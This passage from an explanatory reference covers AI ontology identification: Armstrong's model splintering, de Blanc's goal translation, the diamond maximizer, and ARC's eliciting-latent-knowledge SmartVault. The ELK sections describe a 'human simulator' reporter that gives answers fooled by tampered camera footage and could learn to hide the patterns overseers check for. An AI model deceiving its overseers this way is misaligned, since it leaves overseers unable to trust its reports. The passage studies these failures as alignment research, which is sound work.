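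Filan asked how anyone would program that. Armstrong proposed scoring each extrapolation on a combination of criteria, including simplicity, not reversing at random, and fit with people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences. When Filan asked what "not reversing at random" would mean in practice, Armstrong said that odd extrapolations tend to cancel out in an average. For each one in which a person suddenly stops valuing human life, there is another in which she suddenly values it twice as much, with no reason to prefer either, and the two average to the original value. A full reversal is harder to cancel, because if the original value is 1, a reversal to −1 has to be paired with +3 (this reference's own arithmetic). Filan objected that somebody still has to judge the two departures equally likely. Armstrong agreed that the situation is exactly analogous to the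 problem of induction, where one needs a prior. He would base his on complexity, on the fact that other human values do not flip like this, and on meta-preferences, since most people, if asked, would say that they don't want their values to reverse when a blockchain grows.

This is a reasonable answer, but most of it comes from outside the formalism. {F, E, Q} contains no information about how human values usually behave, and Armstrong said that he was not counting on complexity to save us. The analogy with induction is also incomplete. A scientist who believes that emeralds are grue will discover the mistake when the date passes and newly mined emeralds are still green. But if an agent has a flipped reward function, its predictions about the world will still come true, so nothing will correct it unless people do.

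### Why not start from an ideal model?

Armstrong prefers to study the step from one imperfect model to the next. He thinks that most approaches instead posit an ideal, such as an agent that might avoid these problems because its space of hypotheses is so rich that no new feature could surprise it, and then study how well a real system approximates that ideal.

His most specific argument concerns AIXI, which weighs every computable hypothesis about its observations. When evidence for quantum mechanics arrives, AIXI shifts probability from programs that reproduce classical observations to programs that reproduce quantum ones. But it shifts probability between programs after every observation, and the algorithm treats this shift no differently from any other. An engineer who wants an agent to become careful when its concepts break down would therefore get no signal from it. AIXI itself doesn't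 need one, since its goal concerns only its reward channel. The argument matters for an agent that learns as AIXI does but has a goal about atoms.

A defender of the ideal can reply that a rich enough set of hypotheses would have included the new feature from the start. Armstrong grants that one can always redescribe a change of model this way in retrospect, but he thinks doing so is misleading, because the real difficulty is that the feature was missing and somebody has to decide what to do with it.

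Some of his other reasons are practical. Nobody has a system of morality that a programmer could implement. Moral realists hope to discover one and their opponents hope to construct one, but for now everyone starts with rules of thumb and some idea of what would improve them. A theory that holds in every possible universe is also harder to find than one that holds in ours, and often we need much less than either. If people remove the odd objects before the sorting robot sees them, the robot doesn't need a general theory of rubes. An ideal can also be too narrow. A list of every computable world, for example, leaves out worlds where physics allows hypercomputation, which is computing things that no ordinary computer can.

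He also wants to know when an AI should be cautious. A *quantilizer* picks at random from some top fraction of its possible actions instead of taking the best one, but the fraction doesn't indicate how much caution a situation needs. Armstrong would have the AI become more conservative as its reward splinters further. He compares this to Inverse Reward Design, which treats the designer's reward function as evidence about what she really wants and, at its most cautious, maximises the minimum reward across all the candidate reward functions. With "count red" and "count smooth" as candidates, a furred red cube would be worth nothing, and the AI would stick to ordinary rubes.

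### Repainted cars and white cats

Armstrong describes a continuum from trivial changes to changes of ontology. His example of a trivial change, given on AXRP, was a car in a new colour. It is obviously still a car, so the concept has a single extension. In his notation, a new colour that the old features can already describe enlarges E, the set of environments, but not F, the set of features. This counts as a refinement, as does moving from a training environment to a larger test environment.

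A commenter on his original post thought the link to out-of-distribution behaviour was much weaker than this suggests. The classifier that sorts cats and dogs by colour doesn't refine anything when it is shown a white cat, because its F and Q stay the same. The commenter argued that refinement is a change a learning system makes to itself, whereas leaving the training distribution is something that happens to a system.

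Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since what we learn about one situation may help with the other. The commenter answered that it affects how to prevent the bad situation, but agreed that the remedies afterwards, such as switching the agent off, might be much the same. Armstrong said he was mainly interested in remedies that the agent could apply itself, ideally without anyone switching it off. The commenter then warned against expecting measures of uncertainty to detect every bad situation in advance. Armstrong replied that detection is a matter of degree and only part of what he hoped to automate.

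The commenter also pointed out that in many machine learning systems, including most neural networks, the set of features never changes and all learning happens in the parameters of Q. Any system can be described this way by putting every change into Q. This weakens the objection, because whether a system has "refined its features" is then partly a choice of description, and the distinction between the two situations is less firm.

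But the same flexibility makes the continuum claim less informative. The fact that one notation can express both a repainted car and quantum mechanics is weak evidence that the two should be treated the same way. Armstrong said on AXRP that he could relatively easily construct toy examples in his formalism where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails, and that he did not know whether the formalism was useful except as a thinking tool. His slides list model transitions among the things the formalism does not yet make easy to understand. The size of a step along the continuum also depends on the goal. A new coat of paint is trivial to a driver, but it matters in a city where only yellow cars may pick up passengers.

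### Applying de Blanc's criterion to the furred cube

De Blanc's method produces a single translation of a goal. We can test whether that translation is the right extension of a splintered goal, or whether the method at least reveals that there are several. The following calculation is original to this reference.

The old model has two states, red-smooth (a rube) and blue-furred (a blegg). The new model adds red-furred and blue-smooth. De Blanc requires both models to share the same sensors, so suppose a camera reports red or blue and a probe reports smooth or furred. Each sensor independently makes an error 1% of the time. Without errors, the old model would give the reading "red, furred" a probability of zero, and the divergences would be infinite. The only action is to bring up the next object, whose kind does not depend on the current one. The old model assigns equal probability to rubes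 and bleggs. The new model assigns 49% to each of them and 1% to each mixed kind.

Because successive objects are independent, no term of the criterion depends on both φ and φ⁻¹. We can therefore compare choices of φ using only the two terms that depend on it. One measures how well φ matches the sensor readings, and the other measures how well φ preserves the old model's even odds of a rube or a blegg. All the maps below send ordinary rubes to "rube" and ordinary bleggs to "blegg".

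| Treatment of mixed objects | Probability that red-furred is a rube | Probability that blue-smooth is a rube | Divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By colour | 1 | 0 | 9.006 |
| By texture | 0 | 1 | 9.006 |
| Both are rubes | 1 | 1 | 9.007 |
| Neither is a rube | 0 | 0 | 9.007 |
| Even split | ½ | ½ | 8.852 |

Colour and texture tie exactly. Swapping the two properties turns one map into the other and leaves both models unchanged, so no criterion based only on the models' structure could favour either map. The even split has the lowest total. It turns the old goal of 1 for a rube and 0 for a blegg into 1 for a rube, ½ for each mixed object and 0 for a blegg. This is half of "count red" plus half of "count smooth", so it is one of Armstrong's refactorings. The compromise may suit nobody, because an agent with this goal would accept two furred red cubes in place of one rube,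 even if the designer has no use for furred cubes.

De Blanc's procedure doesn't check for this ambiguity, but a program could detect it from φ by flagging each case in which φ spreads a new state over old states with different scores. In the corridor, such a program would correctly flag the goal "third square" and pass the goal "right end".

Even this repair depends on the symmetry. Suppose the texture probe gets worse and errs 5% of the time, while the camera still errs 1% of the time. The best map now treats a red-furred object as a rube with probability 0.989, and a blue-smooth one as a blegg with the same probability. In the old model, a reading of "red, furred" can come from a rube whose texture the probe misread (probability 0.0495) or from a blegg whose colour the camera misread (0.0095), and the first is now about five times as likely. The method now sorts by colour, and a program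 that flags even splits would probably not flag this result. But only the probe's accuracy has changed, so the designer's wishes are no clearer than before.

So this solution to ontological crises does not solve splintering. It returns one extension where Armstrong needs the set of reasonable ones, and it can choose that extension for reasons unrelated to the goal. A search like de Blanc's could still be useful at an earlier stage, to find the map q that Armstrong's definitions take as given.

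### The five questions

In this example the machine's model changes, but the person's may not, since someone who labels rubes by colour can keep doing so after the machine has learned about texture, glow and metal. Readers can inspect both models because Armstrong wrote them down. With a trained system, someone could learn little about its model from the labels alone. Armstrong describes two agents that each track two features, with none in common, and still agree about every object in training.

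The new model is defined as a refinement of the old one, and the definition includes the map between them. This makes the example easier than the corridor, where de Blanc had to search for a map, but the goal is still harder to extend. Neither model determines whether a furred red cube is a rube, though the factory's purpose might. If the owner wants palladium, the robot should classify objects by what is inside them, because colour and texture were only signs of the contents.

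By Armstrong's standard, a method succeeds if it detects that a reward has split and has acceptable extensions among its candidates, so that the AI can be conservative or get more information. It doesn't have to produce a complete utility function that is right about every possible object. On AXRP, he said that getting the right extrapolation among the candidates is a bigger challenge than choosing it. If an AI is unsure whether its goal is videos of happy people or actual happy people, he said, most of the problem is already solved.

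## The diamond maximizer: a goal whose objects disappear from physics

Armstrong's definitions start from a map between the old model and the new one, which he could write down himself for rubes and bleggs. A machine that discovers new physics by itself won't be given such a map. Soares's MIRI technical report *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015) illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical agent whose only task is to make diamond. The agent's score is the number of carbon atoms covalently bound (joined by shared electrons) to four other carbon atoms, added up over time.

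Soares picked diamond because its structure seems fairly objective, which leaves aside the question of what people really value. The definition is slightly too broad, because it also counts one carbon atom in each molecule of neopentane, a gas (this reference's own example). That atom is bound to the molecule's four other carbon atoms. This does no harm, because the same carbon would score almost five times as much if it were arranged as diamond. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* requires only that a definition have no unforeseen maximum at things we wouldn't call diamonds.

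### Looking for atoms inside a program

Suppose we give this goal to AIXI, whose hypotheses are computer programs. A program that predicts well may contain a model of every atom in the room, but we only know how to read its output, a stream of predicted sensor readings. If we scored the agent on pictures of diamonds, it could fake them, as with other percept goals. To score it on actual diamonds, we would have to find the program's representation of atoms, a task Soares calls ontology identification.

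Soares finds it plausible that any detailed model of a world with diamonds in it has some internal structure that roughly corresponds to atoms. This is probably true of models that people would write, but it could fail badly for an arbitrary program. In Arbital's example, a program might predict AIXI's observations by simulating a different universe, in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and works out what AIXI will see next. To count real diamonds with this program, we would have to decode the civilisation's thoughts, and this would work only if some of them were about diamonds.

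An obvious fix is to allow only hypotheses that we can read. Arbital describes an agent called AIXI-atomic, whose designers know chemistry but not nuclear physics. Every hypothesis it considers is a universe of classical atoms in a fixed format. A carbon atom is represented as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function counts the type-6 objects bound to exactly four other type-6 objects, and a program can compute this count for any future the agent considers. The designers also supply a rule for converting simulated light on the agent's camera into predicted data. The agent updates its probabilities in the usual way and picks the action with the most expected diamond.

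The real world is quantum mechanical, so none of these hypotheses describes it directly. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest remaining explanation is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside that computer. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious how the agent would behave, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds.

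An agent that can believe in quantum physics but gives every quantum world the same utility k behaves in the same way. Let p be the small probability it still assigns to a universe of classical atoms, and D(a) the amount of diamond it expects there if it takes action a. Its expected utility is (1 − p)k + pD(a), so the expected utilities of two actions a and b differ by p(D(a) − D(b)). As long as its actions don't affect p, a smaller p shrinks this difference but doesn't change which action is better, so the agent's choices depend only on what it expects in the classical universe, even if p is one in a trillion (this reference's own derivation).

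Unlike de Blanc's agent, AIXI-atomic never has an ontological crisis. It still fails, even though its utility function returns a number for every hypothesis it will ever consider.

### Parts, isotopes and fields

An agent that can replace its model might start with atoms as basic objects and then learn that they have parts. Common sense suggests that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along, and that the old utility function should now count those nuclei. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and says there are no candidate formulas for it, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

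The new model also distinguishes things that the old one didn't. Carbon nuclei all have six protons, but they can have six neutrons (carbon-12), seven (carbon-13) or eight (carbon-14), and all three form the same chemical bonds. Arbital compares asking whether carbon-14 is really carbon to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees. We used to apply the word "person" to whole human minds, and then learned that minds have parts, some of which chimpanzees share. Knowing exactly which parts chimpanzees have doesn't settle how much we should care about them.

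*Diamond maximizer* stipulates that a carbon atom may have any number of neutrons. About 98.9% of natural carbon is carbon-12, and nearly all the rest is carbon-13. If only carbon-12 counted, an atom in an ordinary diamond would score only if it and its four neighbours were all carbon-12, which has a probability of 0.989⁵, or about 0.946 (this reference's own calculation). The agent would then have a reason to take existing diamonds apart and purify them to gain the remaining 5% or so.

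Whether carbon-14 counts as carbon matters less than it seems to, because the agent would avoid it either way. The agent's score adds up over time, and carbon-14 decays into nitrogen with a half-life of about 5,700 years. In a diamond made entirely of carbon-14, an atom would count for about 1,650 years on average before it or a neighbour decayed (also this reference's own calculation).

The last model contains only quantum fields, with no variable labelled "atom". Soares expects an accurate quantum model to contain systems that correspond to atoms in some way, much as a model made of atoms contains systems that correspond to water. But he warns that the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases. For example, the classical model lists which atoms are bound to which, whereas in a quantum model being bound is a matter of degree, so someone has to define how much counts as a bond.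 *Diamond maximizer* leaves that definition to the reader.

This problem needs attention before machines do original physics. According to Arbital, it is likely to start much earlier, when an agent finds a more efficient way to represent the diamonds it already knows about.

### The proposed remedies

A realistic agent would model the world at several levels, using wings to design an aircraft, atoms to do chemistry and nuclei to do nuclear engineering. If it defines its goal at the level of chemistry, a discovery about quarks might not affect the goal. This is the appeal of *multi-level maps*, but it works only if the agent keeps its chemical level through each change in its model, or if the relation between the old level and its replacement is known. Arbital reports no proposal for how to do probability theory with such maps.

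Another remedy is to search each new model for whatever plays the role diamond played in the old one. In Arbital's sketch, a program looks for things made of six smaller things X near six Y and six Z, each bound to four similar things in a tetrahedral structure. The programmers would need to restrict the agent to a language in which a program can list a model's categories, and the best model in that language would need to have a category like diamond. Even a very general language can fail to meet the second requirement, because its best model might simulate another program that does the actual predicting.

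The description also has a flaw. If X, Y and Z are electrons, protons and neutrons, "six Z" picks out only carbon-12. A programmer who copied it would unknowingly answer the isotope question differently from *Diamond maximizer*.

A program could instead look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, or it could ask the programmers when several candidates fit. To ask them, the agent has to find the programmers in its new model too. If it knows them as things made of carbon atoms, it has the same problem with them as with diamonds. An anonymous commenter on the Arbital page objects that whatever process first taught the agent what a programmer is can do so again under the new physics. The commenter thinks the whole problem comes from the toy example, which tempts people to write "diamond" into a model by hand.

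This is a strong objection to treating AIXI-atomic as a model of any system people would build. Someone who learns nuclear physics doesn't lose track of her friends, and a machine that learned its concepts from experience might not either. But relearning "carbon" from the same examples would not show whether the designers wanted to include carbon-13. The commenter also grants that getting an agent to care about things in the real world is a problem.

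Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* instead proposes that when X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake, then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that heat doesn't exist and stop caring about it, or that heat is real, consists of moving particles, and is as good as ever. The principle favours the second conclusion.

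The page explicitly presents this as a normative claim. Someone who has erased every feeling about warmth is as consistent as someone who values moving particles, so consistency gives no reason to prefer either position. The argument is meant to appeal to someone who is still confused, on the grounds that it makes little sense to end up valuing nothing.

Applied to diamonds, the principle means valuing nuclei and electrons arranged as diamond, which is surely what the designers want. But applying it requires already knowing what diamond consists of, which is what ontology identification was supposed to establish. The principle is also harder to apply when one concept splits into two. The page gives the example of people who had valued the heat of fires and the heat of chilli peppers as one thing. After learning that the two are different, they might value both as before, or they might feel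 differently about one of them.

### When the translation fails

Armstrong has ranked the ways a change of ontology can damage an AI's goal. The ranking is informal and based on his judgement.

| Result of the change | Danger | Armstrong's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can no longer understand the world | None | Very unlikely, because the AI's own findings led to the change |
| Its values are scrambled and beyond its influence | Low | It probably becomes inactive |
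| Its values are scrambled but within its influence | Very high | It seeks power, though people may notice how strange its goal is |
| Its values resemble the old ones with a lot of noise | Maximal | People will find the change hard to notice |
| Its values resemble the old ones with a little noise | High | Some built-in precautions may still work |

Armstrong puts the worst case in the middle of his list because he gives a lot of weight to whether people can see that something has gone wrong. Readers doubted the cases he ranked as safer. One argued that an AI with little influence over its values would not become inactive, because it could gather resources or act for the sake of unlikely worlds in which it had more influence. Armstrong replied that he had meant no influence at all. In the AIXI-atomic calculation, any probability above zero is enough to direct everything the agent does, which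 supports the reader's argument. Another reader pointed out that parts of the AI, such as its memory manager, could keep pursuing their own small aims after the overall goal had stopped making sense.

Counting only carbon-12 is a case of a little noise, and for diamonds the loss is minor. Armstrong rates this row as high because he is thinking of human values, where a small error may leave out something essential. AIXI-atomic doesn't fit the table because its utility function never changes.

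### Whether the splintering formalism covers these crises

Armstrong intends his formalism to cover changes of ontology, and said on AXRP that it may be too general. But the map q in a refinement has to reach every old environment. If an old environment has no counterpart in the new model, the new model is not a refinement and the definition of a refactored reward does not apply.

Diamonds meet this requirement. Every arrangement of classical atoms in the old model has counterparts among arrangements of nuclei and electrons, and q groups them by number of protons. Armstrong said on AXRP that in physics the extrapolations are mostly "already there", with general relativity and energy as a possible exception. For diamonds, this means atoms are a good approximation to something in the quantum model.

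Even so, the choice of q can conceal a decision about values. In an example made up for this reference, an old model classifies each atom as carbon or something else, and a new model also distinguishes carbon-12 from carbon-14. If q sends both isotopes to "carbon", a refactoring of the old reward must count both. If q covers only carbon-12 and the other elements, it still reaches every old environment, and carbon-14 can have any score. Both maps satisfy the definition, but the agent would find that its reward has split only under the narrower one. The broader map matches historical usage, because chemists called both isotopes carbon before they knew about isotopes. But a designer who supplied that map would have decided that carbon-14 counts without being asked.

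The formalism also doesn't help find q among quantum fields. A solution to splintering would therefore help the diamond maximizer with isotopes only after someone had identified the atoms in those fields.

### Concepts with no successor

Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travelled through the ether, a medium filling all of space. Its disappearance from physics is one of Armstrong's standard examples of splintering. On AXRP, Filan asked him which concept had splintered when physicists abandoned the ether. Armstrong first suggested Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, then switched to energy and inertial mass when Filan questioned that example. Energy and inertial mass survive in relativity in an altered form, whereas the ether does not survive at all.

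Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a laboratory at rest in the ether. Its old model has two environments that differ only in whether the laboratory is at rest or moving at 30 kilometres per second. Nothing in relativity corresponds to this difference. A map sends each new environment to only one old environment, so it cannot reach both, and the new model is not a refinement (this reference's own argument). Someone could restore the map by stipulating, for example, that "at rest in the ether" means "at rest relative to the distant stars". The agent would then have a goal again, but nothing about the ether makes the stars the right substitute.

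Aristotle's physics, the first physical model listed in Armstrong's slides, is a mixed case. Water, one of its four elements, survives in modern physics as a compound, but fire, as a substance that naturally moves upwards, has no counterpart.

Armstrong's *Technical model refinement formalism* allows features that have no value in some worlds, such as the height of white light. It can therefore describe models with and without an ether, but it cannot connect the two as a refinement. A later version of his mathematics replaces the map with a looser relation, under which any set of old environments must correspond to new ones that are at least as probable. This fails for the ether too, because a set with no counterpart corresponds to probability zero. Armstrong has also proposed gauging the severity of a crisis by measuring how far two models are from fitting together. An agent could use this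 measure to decide when to stop, but not to find a new goal.

*Technical model refinement formalism* counts a reward as splintered whenever it lacks a unique natural refactoring, which apparently includes having none. Armstrong's definition, which requires two natural refactorings that disagree, would miss that case. The broader wording seems better for safety, since an agent with no acceptable extension of its goal has at least as much reason to stop as an agent with two. As written, though, it applies only to refinements, so the ether would not trigger it.

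When the theory behind a value fails, people can also go back to the feelings they had before they learned the theory. *Rescuing the utility function* illustrates this with caloric, the fluid that scientists once took heat to be. Someone who had decided that caloric made warmth good could give up on warmth when the theory failed, or look for the closest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity. She could also go back to her earlier feelings about warmth and attach them to the motion of particles. The page describes going back as more appealing when a value grew out of a factual mistake, and treats the loss of belief in a god whose commands define goodness in the same way. It leaves open how many of a person's explicit moral theories to keep in general.

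A person had feelings about warmth before she had a theory of it, and she can go back to them when the theory changes, but an agent may have only the formula its designers wrote. The page describes aliens in a similar position, who are born with the sense that a Hive Queen knows everything and that right action means obeying her. When they learn that she doesn't know everything, they have no earlier intuitions to return to. An engineer could help an agent by recording why she wanted the laboratory at rest in the ether. If she wanted accurate measurements of light, the agent could pursue those instead. But this record would have to be added to Armstrong's formalism, in which a reward is just a function on environments.

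In the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that the term "ontology identification problem" covers several problems that need different methods. The thesis treats changes in a model's level of detail separately from *warrantless goals*, such as finding the sister of someone who has no sister. In that example the concept of a sister is still sound, and the agent only learns that nobody fits it. The ether is a worse case because the concept itself has no place in the new theory. The danger is similar in both cases. If every likely world scores the same, the agent bases its choices on the unlikely ones, and it might use all its resources on the remote chance that the sister or the ether exists.

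### The five questions

The agent's model changes in this example, and the agent may learn physics that no person knows. Soares argues that a theory of intelligent agents shouldn't assume present-day physics is correct, which rules out waiting for the final theory and defining diamond in its terms.

The designers can inspect the old model because they wrote it. Whether they can inspect the new one depends on how the agent represents its hypotheses. They can read every hypothesis of AIXI-atomic, but that agent cannot learn the true physics. AIXI can learn to predict almost anything, using hypotheses the designers cannot read.

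The new model refines the old one in the case of diamonds, so a map between the two exists, although somebody has to find it. A model without the ether replaces the old one instead, so no map exists unless somebody invents a substitute for the ether.

An agent would be wrong to stop counting an ordinary diamond as a diamond after any of these discoveries. Physics does not settle whether every carbon isotope should count as carbon for the goal, so the designers have to choose. If the new physics has nothing that corresponds to a concept in the goal, they may have to abandon the goal and return to the purpose behind it.

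The agent succeeds if it actually fills the world with diamond. This is a harder test than de Blanc's, but Arbital also makes the problem easier by allowing the agent unlimited computing power, so a solution need not be practical. In 2015, Soares cited de Blanc's paper as a preliminary examination and described the problem as still open.

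## The diamond in the SmartVault: finding a human concept inside an AI's model

The designers of a diamond maximizer have to find diamonds inside hypotheses that they may be unable to read. The owner of ARC's SmartVault has the same difficulty, but she only needs a true answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", not a score for every arrangement of matter. With that answer for each plan the AI considers, she could reject plans that would lose the diamond even though the predictor forecasts reassuring footage.

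Christiano and colleagues propose to get these answers from a *reporter*. They picture the predictor as a neural network that infers what is happening in the vault and then turns the result into video. The reporter is an extra component that turns the same internal result into answers to questions. To train it, people label scenes from the *easy set*, in which a weak AI operates the vault and anyone can tell what happened from the footage and the list of actions. The weak AI may tamper with the camera, but only clumsily. Christiano and colleagues hope that a reporter trained on these scenes will also answer truthfully when a stronger system does things that nobody can follow.

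### Two reporters with the same score

To see what training might produce, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the people reason with *Bayes nets*. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which the probabilities of each variable's values depend on the variables that point to it. In the predictor's net, some variables might describe the voltage on a wire and others whether a robber is in the room.

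A *direct translator* computes each variable in the human net from variables in the predictor's net. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human net has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the human variable accordingly.

A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted footage from the predictor. It works out what a person would conclude from them and gives that as its answer. If the footage would fool a person, the answer is wrong.

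On the easy set nothing fools the labellers, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same training score. The direct translator can't score higher than the human simulator, because the labels are human judgements about footage, and the human simulator computes those judgements. A few labelling mistakes would give the human simulator a higher score, since it reproduces them.

### The builder and the breaker

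ARC tests training methods on paper, in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a method, and the breaker describes a possible world in which the method produces a bad reporter. The world can be unlikely but must be coherent. The breaker also has to show that the reporter's answer is clearly wrong and that the predictor has the information needed for a correct answer. Christiano and colleagues say they are this strict because they fear that a method could work for human-level AI and fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to invent another.

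In early proposals, the builder tries to get better labels. One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and label the scene herself. If the camera has a hundred software flaws and she exploits one, an observer who checks only three others will miss it. A reporter that imitates this observer is now penalized. But the operator's plan still uses only ideas that people have, so the breaker describes a reporter that imitates an ideally thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter fits every label and fails only when the AI uses a physical effect unknown to people.

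The builder can respond by having AI assistants teach people more science. The breaker answers that *gradient descent*, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's parameters, may find useful knowledge far more efficiently than any process that also makes people understand it. Predicting how a protein folds could take much less work than explaining why it folds that way. Since ARC wants a method that adds little to the resources needed for training, those extra resources may run out before people understand what the AI knows.

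The builder's next proposal, *imitative generalization*, replaces the teaching with a program that searches directly for the change to the human model that would let people make the best predictions. People then label scenes using the improved model. The breaker replies with a case in which the best model has no variables for "diamond" or "robber". People could use this model to predict the footage, but they couldn't use it to label anything else. This counterexample is the ontology mismatch, and none of the proposed ways of getting better labels removes it.

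Christiano and colleagues don't think this makes the problem hopeless. They compare the problem to receiving the source code of a simulated universe we live in. Working out the code ourselves might take tens of thousands of years, but if we were given it, we might match its parts to everyday objects much sooner, and the right match might be obvious once found. But they have no description of how anyone would recognise the right match.

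### Penalties on the wrong kind of reporter

The builder can also keep the labels unchanged and add a *regularizer*, a penalty that makes training favour one reporter over another with the same score. An obvious choice is to penalise size, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues show how this can fail with an example from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Imagine people who can see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and who think in terms of objects, such as one that drifts diagonally. A direct translator has to store each object's exact pattern of cells, so its size grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. A human simulator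 needs only the rules for how the objects behave, which grow more slowly. If the patterns are large enough, the penalty favours the human simulator.

Penalising computation time has the same weakness, though the breaker's argument is less certain here because Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a clever enough set of training questions could make direct translation the faster option.

Another penalty discourages the reporter from waiting for the finished footage. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has established that the robber takes the diamond, but the human simulator seems to need the whole video, in case the robber's fake screen tears later. The breaker then imagines a robber who disables the camera perfectly and steals only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is disabled, a reporter can establish that people will believe the diamond is safe, so it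 can quickly give the wrong answer, "safe", before the predictor has determined whether the theft happens.

The report's most promising check may be for consistency across many scenes. Suppose some innocent-looking action gives a 49% chance of undetectable tampering and a 1% chance that the vault really stops the thief. Either way, the diamond will look safe. People know of no link between the action and tampering, so they find the two explanations equally likely. The human simulator therefore reports each with a probability of about 25%, but reports both together only 0.5% of the time, when independent events would coincide about 6% of the time. An overseer could penalise this suspicious pattern. The breaker replies that a reporter could learn which patterns people look for and adjust its answers to hide them, which might be easier than translating. Christiano and colleagues call this argument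 "very far from watertight".

The builder ends the exchange without a method that survives every counterexample, though the breaker hasn't found a counterexample that clearly defeats them all. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that the worst-case problem has a solution. We can infer little from this about how often human simulators arise in practice, because the breaker needs only one coherent story to defeat a method. Experiments on trained models address that question.

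### Questions with clear answers

The breaker can win only by asking a *narrow* question, meaning one with a clear answer for anyone who understands what happened. This rules out many of the hard cases discussed so far, such as whether a furred red cube is a rube.

Ontology identification doesn't require the AI to share human concepts. Suppose an AI represents the world as constantly changing fields, and somebody asks it whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago. "Yes" is the right answer if the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. If it looks the same because somebody swapped it for an identical one, a plain "yes" is clearly wrong. These two explanations are different, even though philosophers can argue about how many parts of a chair can be replaced before it becomes a different chair.

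Christiano and colleagues apply the same idea to miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease. If ten guests fall ill after a party and people explain such clusters by miasma, an AI that models viruses should answer that miasma was present if a virus made them ill, and that it was absent if a poisoner targeted them. They admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, and they would not count a mistake about miasma as a failure. Still, the example suggests that a concept from a false theory could survive by referring to whatever causes the pattern people had noticed. This doesn't help with an agent whose goal is to be at rest in the ether, because experiments found no effect of motion through the ether, so the concept has nothing to refer to.

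Christiano and colleagues think ontology identification differs from ontological crises mostly in framing. De Blanc considers an agent that already has a goal when it replaces its model, whereas ARC starts with a model produced by gradient descent and asks what is in it. Christiano and colleagues also rely less on the assumption that the inside of the predictor looks like a world model. John Wentworth's *pointers problem* is to determine which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another world model, correspond to the hidden variables in an agent's own model. They regard this problem as essentially equivalent to ontology identification.

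Calling the difference "mostly framing" seems fair for finding the concept. But it understates the difference in what happens next, because an agent in an ontological crisis has to act under the new model, including when the question has no clear answer.

### De Blanc's criterion in the vault

Christiano and colleagues argue in a footnote that de Blanc's method for translating goals would not find the direct translator, despite the similarity between the problems. When tampering makes one state look like another, the translation that best satisfies the method's criterion maps the first state to the second. A small example, calculated for this reference, shows why this happens and what could change the result.

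Suppose the human model has two states, "present" and "absent". The AI's model has three states, "present", "absent" and "faked". In "faked", the diamond is gone and a picture hides the empty pedestal. The camera makes no errors, so it shows a diamond in "present" and "faked" and an empty pedestal in "absent". The only action is to wait, which changes nothing in either model.

Translating "faked" as "present" correctly predicts what the camera shows. Translating it as "absent" predicts an empty pedestal, which the camera never shows in the "faked" state, so the divergence is infinite. The lowest possible total is 2 ln 2 (about 1.39) rather than zero, because three states cannot be kept distinct in a model with only two. Only the map that sends "faked" to "present" reaches this minimum, and it gives the human simulator's answer. The translated goal therefore scores a vault whose diamond has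 been stolen and replaced by a convincing picture as highly as one that still holds the diamond.

We can add an action, "search", in which a guard pulls down anything in front of the pedestal. In the AI's model, this turns "faked" into "absent" and leaves the other states unchanged. In the human model, which has no fakes, a search changes nothing. Translating "faked" as "present" now conflicts with the result of the search, while translating it as "absent" conflicts with the picture. The criterion selects a mixture of the two translations, which depends on how many such actions there are.

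| Actions available in both models | Probability that the best map gives "faked" to "present" |
|---|---|
| Wait | 1 |
| Wait, and one action that exposes a fake | 0.68 |
| Wait, and two actions that expose a fake | 0.24 |

Actions that reveal the difference push the map towards the true answer. But the theft is the same in all three rows, and the probability falls from 0.68 to 0.24 only because the criterion adds a penalty for every action. A designer who lists "send a guard" and "send a dog" separately therefore gets a different goal from one who lists "search". With only one action that reveals the difference, an agent that could always fake the picture would prefer to do so whenever its chance of saving the real diamond was below 68%.

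The method works much better if people have a concept of the fake. If the human model has the same three states as the AI's, waiting alone still leaves a tie between the correct matching and one that swaps "present" with "faked", because those two states look the same and neither changes. Adding the search breaks the tie, since only the correct matching then has a total of zero. ARC's hard cases lack both advantages, because the tampering relies on facts missing from the human model and no available action exposes it.

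### Would a working reporter resolve a crisis?

Suppose someone found a direct translator, and the vault's AI then replaced its model of physics. The AI could score each future it considered by the reporter's answer to whether the diamond was there. The goal would stay in human terms and wouldn't need a separate translation. A direct translator for this one question is a translation map in de Blanc's sense, from the AI's states to "present" and "absent". So a solution to ELK would serve as φ wherever the old concept clearly applies or clearly doesn't.

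Finding the human concept in an AI's model would not settle the unclear cases. For goals like keeping people safe, Christiano and colleagues reply that if it has become ambiguous whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so the AI can treat such futures as bad. That works well for an AI acting as a guard, but a diamond maximizer that scored every unclear case as zero might not count carbon-13, and would then have a reason to take good diamonds apart.

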